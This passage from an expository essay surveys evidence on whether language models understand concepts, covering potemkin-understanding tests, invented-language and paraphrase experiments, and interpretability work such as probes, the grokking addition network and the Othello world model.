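A model might fail such tasks because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, like the person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, or because it has no settled idea of it. To distinguish these explanations, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of every concept, and then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether each of its own examples was an instance of the concept.

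They extended this into a procedure that needs no human markers. The model answers an MMLU question. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them and marks its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong.

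The table shows each model's failure rates as percentages. The last two columns show how often a model disagreed with its own examples and with the expected marks for its own answers.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Own examples | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 | 41 |
| Claude-3.5 | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 23 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 | 43 |
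| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 | 25 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 | 41 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8 | 33 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 2 | 33 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 | 11 | 31 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rates for classifying and for both kinds of self-marking so that a model guessing yes or no at random would get a rate of 1. Their published overall figures are therefore 0.55, 0.22 and 0.62.

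The averages hide large differences between subjects. Gemini-2.0 wrote no correct game-theory examples, while Claude-3.5 made no mistakes in its examples of biases. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9 per cent of the game-theory examples but 41 per cent of the Reddit posts, tying with Qwen2-VL for the worst result on the posts. Psychologists can disagree about whether someone on Reddit is "catastrophizing", so some of the errors on the posts may be differences of opinion.

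DeepSeek-R1 also shows that a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. It rejected only 2 per cent of its own examples but misclassified 24 per cent of those written by people, perhaps because its own were textbook examples that were easy to recognise. A low score can also come from a consistent but mistaken idea. A person who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will reject every real haiku, and might score only 50 per cent on a set of ten poems, which is lower than most of these models would score. But one correction would put all of that person's answers right, because they follow from a definite idea.

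Mancoridis and colleagues call the self-marking result a lower bound on misunderstanding. If a model marks its own right answer as wrong, as Claude did with the cousins, the marking error still counts as misunderstanding. The procedure misses only the wrong answers that a model marks as right. However, a model can disagree with its earlier answer without misunderstanding the concept. In some trials, the model had to introduce a subtle error into an answer and later mark the altered answer as wrong. If the change was harmless, a model that correctly accepted the answer would be counted as misunderstanding the concept. A disagreement caused by an arithmetic mistake would be counted the same way.

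### Would people do better?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to using definitions as the keystone. It argues that students memorise definitions and typical problems and pass exams without understanding much. If a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands a concept, then a model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it may be making a mistake that people also make.

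Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tried larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. The published version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the share of concepts understood rose from 19 per cent with the definition alone to 40 per cent with four classifications. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a modest gain, but the test is strict. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get ten in a row right only 35 per cent of the time.

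They also give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. It then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any length between 5 and 9 would work. A person would probably make this mistake only through carelessness. But they chose these examples to make their point, and nobody gave the full set of tasks to people. Some tasks look hard for anyone. One asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which all the numbers differ and a set number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. Many economics students could define Pareto optimality and still get this task wrong at the first attempt.

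The LessWrong post's author also accuses the paper of doubling its rates to make them look bigger, but the post's corrected table wrongly halves the writing and editing rates, which had not been doubled. The post's author still thinks that people would fail less often than the models did. That seems likely, but the study had no human comparison. It shows that these models applied concepts unreliably, but not how much their mistakes differed from those people would make.

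All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones. The closest test is a small one in *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), which includes seven problems where a stated definition overrides a term's usual meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved five. Seven problems are too few to show whether the gap between defining a term and using it has closed.

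### Whether tests made for people suit models

Psychologists have a version of the worry about keystones. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare giving a model an intelligence test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

Their argument starts from how psychologists make a test. They write items for a certain population, such as English-speaking adults, and check on a sample how strongly each item is related to the trait. A common model for the score on item i is

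Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is a constant for the item, εᵢ is noise, and λᵢ, the loading, is how much the answer depends on the trait. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores from a person and a model need not mean equal amounts of anything.

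Sühr and colleagues use personality tests to show how averages mislead. Such tests pair opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of one of them. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both contradicts itself by agreeing that it is both talkative and quiet. With the second score reversed to 2, its average is 3. This makes the model look like an ordinary person, since the averages for the five main traits in one human sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66.

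In these terms, a definition seems to have a high loading for people and a low one for the models in the potemkin study. People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, but the models defined nearly every concept well, including many they went on to misapply. A tester could therefore predict very little about a model's other answers from its definitions.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests specifically for it. This is reasonable for intelligence and personality, because psychologists define those traits by how people differ from one another. It is less convincing for haikus. Whether a poem has lines of five, seven and five syllables doesn't depend on who is counting, so a tester can show the same poems to a person and a model and compare how many each gets right. But the tester can't ask a model one question and assume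 its answers to the rest, as they might with a person.

### Languages invented for the test

Potemkin tests start with a success and look for failures, whereas Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked for successes that familiar text could not explain. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others, and many people use it for the view that a language model only reuses surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together. To test a strong form of that view, Zimmerman and colleagues used English to describe the rules of invented languages, gave no example sentences, and chose rules that made the right output very unlike ordinary text.

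They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without its step-by-step "thinking" mode. Each produced 50 outputs per task, and the seven tasks fall into three families.

In each story task, the model wrote about 20 sentences. The first prompt asked for a story in English. The second also asked for an ordinary English story, but listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only echo their prompts, the list should have had a similar effect with the second and third prompts. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs when the list was only mentioned, and 57 per cent when the model had to use it. The figures were 0.6 and 71 per cent for OLMo 2, and 2 and 63 per cent for Qwen3 with thinking. Llama's two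 results were not reliably different.

In the double-verb tasks, the model had to add an irrelevant second verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. In one version, the extra verb also had to be unrelated in meaning and feel random. Verbs near one another in English text strongly tend to be related, so this instruction went against the usual pattern. All the models chose less closely related verbs when told to, as measured by the cosine between the words' vectors, but they tended to mark fewer verbs correctly.

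The translation tasks were the hardest. One has about 15 rules, including a change of tense endings. In the first language, -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that just copies the ending -qw therefore moves the event from the past to the future. The other task has about 17 rules, and its answer is mostly digits and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. For instance, "two" in the prompt becomes "2" in the answer.

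On the task with letters, every model's output was closer to the right answer than random strings were. With digits, only Qwen3 with thinking did well. The typical similarity between its output and the right answer was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama. Qwen3 with thinking also got some translations exactly right.

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They concluded that the outputs look bizarre judged only by which strings usually follow which, but systematic in light of what the instructions mean, so something in the models must represent the content of the instructions. They call this "meaning-mediated abstraction", and say it is not evidence of humanlike understanding, or of reasoning.

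### Does the inference hold?

The results rule out the crudest kind of parroting, in which a model repeats rare letters because it has just seen them, but they are less effective against a subtler kind. On many web pages, people describe an invented language and then write in it, and what they write is usually made of the pieces they have just listed. A model could have learnt that general pattern and used it for the story tasks without understanding much of the instructions.

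That explanation is much less plausible for the translations, where borrowing pieces from the prompt gives the wrong tense. But here the evidence is weaker than 50 outputs per model suggests, because all 50 are attempts at the same task with the same answer. They show how reliably a model handles that task, not how it would do with other invented languages. Random strings are also too easy to beat when the prompt contains most of the letters in the answer, so a better comparison would be a program that shuffles pieces of the prompt. The exact translations avoid both objections, and one good case is enough to show that an ability exists. To find out how general the ability is, a tester could have a computer generate new endings and new sentences for every attempt. This would also guard against leaks, which may have happened during pilot work, when ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule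 weeks after the team had tried it out.

If the inference holds, it concerns the English instructions, not the invented words. The man in Searle's Chinese room can follow rules for symbols he doesn't understand because the rules are in English, which he does understand. By the same reasoning, a model that turns -qw into -jx may know nothing about the invented language, but its success is evidence that it can use the English instructions competently and can distinguish mentioning a list from telling someone to use it. Searle would answer that a computer handles the English by its form too. Zimmerman and colleagues' experiment can't settle that, and they don't claim it does.

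### The same question in other words

A simpler test of coherence is to ask the same question twice in different words. The right answer must stay the same, whereas in *GSM-Symbolic* it could differ because the names and numbers changed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this simpler test in *Same Question, Different Answers*, with 13 models and four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy usually changed little, but the models answered many questions correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Such mismatches reached a rate of more than 23 per cent.

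Both findings can be true, because a model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it loses 12 right answers and gains 12 others when the questions are reworded, it still scores 80, but 24 per cent of its answers have switched between right and wrong. A model that had stored answers to the original wording should lose more right answers than it gains. When accuracy hardly changes, the gains and losses nearly balance, so stored answers can't be the main explanation for the switches.

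Faghih and colleagues also found that models often got a question right in at least one wording, and they suggest that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably retrieve it. That may be so, but guessing can produce a similar result. A model that guesses afresh each time on a four-option question has about a 76 per cent chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

Some switching would occur even if the wording stayed the same, because models choose their words partly at random. Researchers can control for this by repeating the original question, as de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) did with 19 scientific problems in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*. The most stable of their seven models was one of the smaller ones, Qwen3-30B, for which altering the problem made little difference in 80 per cent of cases. But they measured how similar each answer's text was to a reference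 solution, not whether the answer was correct, and Qwen3-30B's answers were on average less similar to the solutions than those of a far less stable Hermes model.

Some newer models seem more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings of at least nine of the ten scenarios. This is only mildly reassuring with so few pairs, because a model that gave matching verdicts just 80 per cent of the time would do that well in more than a third of such tests. Matching yes-or-no answers are also easy to achieve, since a model that condemned the person in every scenario would be perfectly consistent.

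### How much incoherence counts against a model

The potemkin study and the constructed-language study both tested GPT-4o, and their different results are compatible because they support different kinds of claim. GPT-4o couldn't complete a haiku whose form it had just explained in the potemkin study, but it could tell which list to use and which to ignore in the constructed-language study. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that models can sometimes act on the content of an instruction, and a few clear successes are enough to support this. A few clear failures are enough for Mancoridis and colleagues, who argue that a model's right answers don't guarantee that its other answers will be right. A model with a real but patchy command of language would produce both results, and would also change some of its answers when a question was reworded.

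Whether this counts as understanding depends on how much inconsistency we allow, and people are inconsistent too. Someone can state the rule that "its" has no apostrophe when it means "belonging to it", correct the mistake in a colleague's letter and then make it in their own. We put this down to inattention because the person sees the mistake when we point it out and gets most other cases right. We should make the same allowance for a model if its errors follow the same pattern. But if errors are as common as in the potemkin study, where GPT-4o rejected nearly a third of its own examples, it is hard to say which concept the model has. Such inconsistency is stronger evidence than an ordinary wrong answer that the model in question lacks a humanlike grasp of the concept.

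Fully coherent answers would be strong evidence that a model uses language competently, but that evidence would still be behavioural. Block's lookup table also gave consistent replies. Fresh examples and new wordings can rule out a table like that, but they can't rule out a system like the man in Searle's Chinese room, whose answers in Chinese could be as consistent as a native speaker's.

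## What a look inside the model adds

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that behaviour alone can't show whether someone has a map. In his example, Maha is driving home from work when her partner rings and asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she comes home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. Or she may have tried one street after another, or turned right at every corner out of a habit that happens to lead to the school. Failure wouldn't show that she lacked a map either, because she could have a perfect one and run into roadworks.

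Nobody can easily check whether Maha has a map in her head, but researchers can look for one in a language model if they have its parameters, because they can record every number it computes. As a model works through a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these numbers do.

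### Probing and intervention

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model keeps track of where the Vargas' clock is. She writes thousands of stories in which something ends up in either a school or a library, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. Then she trains a much smaller program, called a probe, to tell from those numbers alone where the object is. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

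score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, and w and b are a list of weights and a constant that the probe learns. A positive score means the school and a negative one the library. If the probe is right about stories it has not seen, the activations carry information about the object's location. Yetman measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. If half the stories end at the school, someone who hasn't read them is uncertain by one bit, and activations that always reveal the location remove the whole bit.

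A successful probe can still mislead. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), raise the worry that the activations might preserve little more than the words of the story, and that the probe might compute the location itself. Researchers therefore prefer small, simple probes. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property. Yetman describes an experiment in which probes learnt to use LLaMA's activations to tell true statements from false ones, with 72 to 97 per cent accuracy. Some did worse than guessing on negated versions of the statements, so they had probably not found a general marker of truth.

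A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. To test whether it does, the tester changes the activations and lets the model continue from there. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that predicts "apples" rather than "apple" after "I ate these". If a probe has found where the model marks "these" as plural, the tester can change the mark to singular, and "apple" should become more likely. A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a successful probe that the model uses the information, because changing a mark the model didn't use would not affect its prediction.

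An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from burning fat and lightning at the same moment, and would have burnt down from either one alone. A network may likewise have two mechanisms that do the same job, so disabling one may change nothing even if the network was using it.

### A network that learnt to add on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail how a tiny network did addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn and 13 more, so the answer is 13. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest. They did not give it the rule, and they represented each number as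 an arbitrary symbol.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on these rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Inside, the network had turned addition into rotation. It placed each number a at the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, where k is a whole number. It then combined the angles for a and b, using formulas familiar from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Finally, it gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

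Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is largest for the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With k = 1 alone, the right answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, would score 1 and its neighbour, 14, would score 0.998, so the two would be hard to tell apart. With all five values weighted equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

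Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing frequencies from the network's output. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others. They then made similar changes to copies of the network saved during training, to see how much the network relied on the circles at each stage.

| Passes through the training sums | Training sums | Unseen sums | Inside the network |
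|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Rises to 100% | Low | It memorises answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | 100% | Low | The circle method develops |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | 100% | Rises to nearly 100% | The memorised answers fade |

The network scored the same on the training sums whether it had memorised the answers or was calculating them, so a leaked test cannot distinguish the two. The score on unseen sums did reveal the change, but only after staying low for about 8,000 passes while the general method was taking shape. A high score on new items is therefore stronger evidence that a network has a general method than a low score is that it lacks one.

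Behaviour alone was enough to rule out a lookup table here, since the network could not have stored answers it had never received. The researchers could also test every remaining sum, which nobody can do with stories about clocks. By looking inside the network, they learnt which method had replaced the table, and when. The switch depended on weight decay or some similar pressure towards small parameters, without which the network went on memorising.

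### A board that nobody had described

In Othello, players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of squares, such as E3 or D6, not the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. When the researchers retrained it without games that opened at C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games, the figure was still 0.02 per cent.

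They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, while more flexible probes got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. The same kind of flexible probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so the probes' accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a single changed square, and compared the model's moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. This intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

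*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Those probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" could read the board too. A probe may therefore fail only because the tester chose the wrong property. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learnt the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

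### Enough of the board

A model may use a representation of the board to choose legal moves without using it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training Othello models on small new tasks in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. If a model relies on the board, it should treat two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board and differently when they lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the same board and 0.62 for different boards. An identical transformer without prior Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had not helped the first model use the board on a new task.

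Vafa and colleagues also trained models to write out the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the moves they allowed were frequently the right ones. The models had apparently recovered "enough of" the board to find legal moves. This is compatible with the results of the earlier interventions, which tested whether the model used the board for the task it was trained on.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the planets' positions at regular intervals. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a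 different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The model could predict orbits but had not learned Newton's law.

The test may have been too hard in one respect. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so positions alone reveal little about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's law. But this doesn't account for the three formulas that leave out distance altogether.

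These results support the view that models rely on bundles of shallow rules. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that looked inside models and found "bags of heuristics", one for Othello and the other for arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite work by Nikankin, the lead author of the arithmetic study, as evidence that large models add somewhat as the small network did, by combining several repeating patterns.

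Both descriptions may be fair. To add 47 and 28, a model might use one rule that gives the last digit, 5, and another that puts the total in the seventies. Each rule is shallow, but together they give 75, and they would also work for sums the model has never seen. These rules are neither a lookup table nor the method schools teach. Whether to call them an understanding of addition depends on how wide a range of sums they can handle.

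### Features and circuits in large models

The Othello and addition networks are small, and each learnt a single task. In a large language model, probing for one property at a time is slow, and the same neuron may help represent hundreds of things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. The items, called features, often correspond to something people can recognise.

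Beckmann and Queloz describe one such feature, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, when a text described the bridge without naming it, and when the model was given a picture of it. The feature was most active for that bridge and less active for others. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

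This is much closer to a concept than a stored string of words is. But the intervention is less convincing than the one on the Othello board, because it pushed the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers also disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find a model's own features rather than patterns the method itself produces.

Other work separates recall from computation. A 2025 study by Menta and colleagues, cited by Yetman, found that attention in the later layers is mostly responsible for reciting training text, while the earlier layers matter more for generalising. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers at Anthropic have traced circuits, groups of components that carry out one job together, for tasks such as planning a poem and making a medical diagnosis. One circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku detects when a line of text is nearly full by rotating a representation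 of the number of characters so far to compare it with the line length. A stored list of answers could not do this for a new sentence. All these models are now old, and nobody can fully explain how any of them works.

### Are language models lookup tables?

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the null hypothesis that a language model works like Block's machine, which looks up every reply, and seeing whether the evidence refutes it. They take this hypothesis seriously because neural networks can memorise a great deal. In one experiment, networks learnt random labels for huge numbers of items, which they could do only by memorising them. Millière and Buckner nevertheless conclude that language models are more than lookup tables, since they can also combine patterns from their training text into something new.

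Yetman's argument against the lookup view depends on a definition of representation. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables reliable behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The Othello model's record of the board meets all four conditions, and a lookup table would not need such a record.

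Yetman also uses Patel and Pavlick's work on colour words. Given 60 examples of colour codes and their names, GPT-3 included the right name for a new code among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When the experimenters rotated the whole colour space, so that every pairing was new but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36 per cent. It was 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairings randomly. Memorised pairs would not explain why the rotation made so little difference.

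A defender of the lookup view can propose a looser table that groups similar inputs together. A translation program might store "kitten" with the French *chaton*, and then also translate "kitty" as *chaton* because "kitty" shares several pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups are themselves representations of features of the input. This preserves the claim that models represent things, but if sorting words by pairs of letters counts as representing, then a system can represent things without understanding much. Yetman deliberately leaves the question of understanding open.

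Goldstein and Levinstein argue that memorisation threatens only theories on which representing the world requires robust models or reasoning, since even a memorised answer can carry information. In response to that threat, they note that the addition network discarded its memorised answers and that the Othello model could handle the missing quarter of the games. They conclude that language models do not simply use shallow heuristics. The two experiments are too narrow to support this general claim, and the later work on Othello counts against it.

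Beckmann and Queloz give a more cautious answer that fits the evidence better. They argue that a single model contains many kinds of mechanism, so the useful question is which of them handles a given task. Even the Othello model seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board towards the end of a game, when almost any empty square is a legal move and a simpler rule is enough.

### What a mechanism can settle

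Suppose a probe has found where a model records the location of the Vargas' clock. A tester who worries that the story has leaked into the training data could change that record from the school to the library just before the model answers. If the model was following the story, it should now answer "the library", and it should also say that the family must go there to collect the clock. If it still answers "the school", it may have been reciting a stored answer, though a second record of the location could have the same effect. To see whether the change normally works, the tester would need to try it on new stories, where recitation is impossible.

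An experiment like this would answer Block's objection for the task in question, because it provides evidence of how the model produced its answer. But it requires access to the model's activations, which companies seldom give to outsiders. It also provides little evidence about other tasks, as the planets and the random labels show.

Whether what we find inside a model is evidence of understanding depends on the theory of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish between forming concepts, keeping track of facts and finding the principle behind the facts, and they count the addition network as an example of the last. Someone who accepts that account can learn a lot about understanding by looking inside a model.

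Searle would not accept the Othello result as evidence of understanding, because his argument lets the programmers write any rules they like. They could have the man in the Chinese room keep an eight-by-eight grid of squiggles and update it after each message. If someone altered one of the squiggles, his next reply would change just as the Othello model's did, and he still wouldn't know that he was playing a game.
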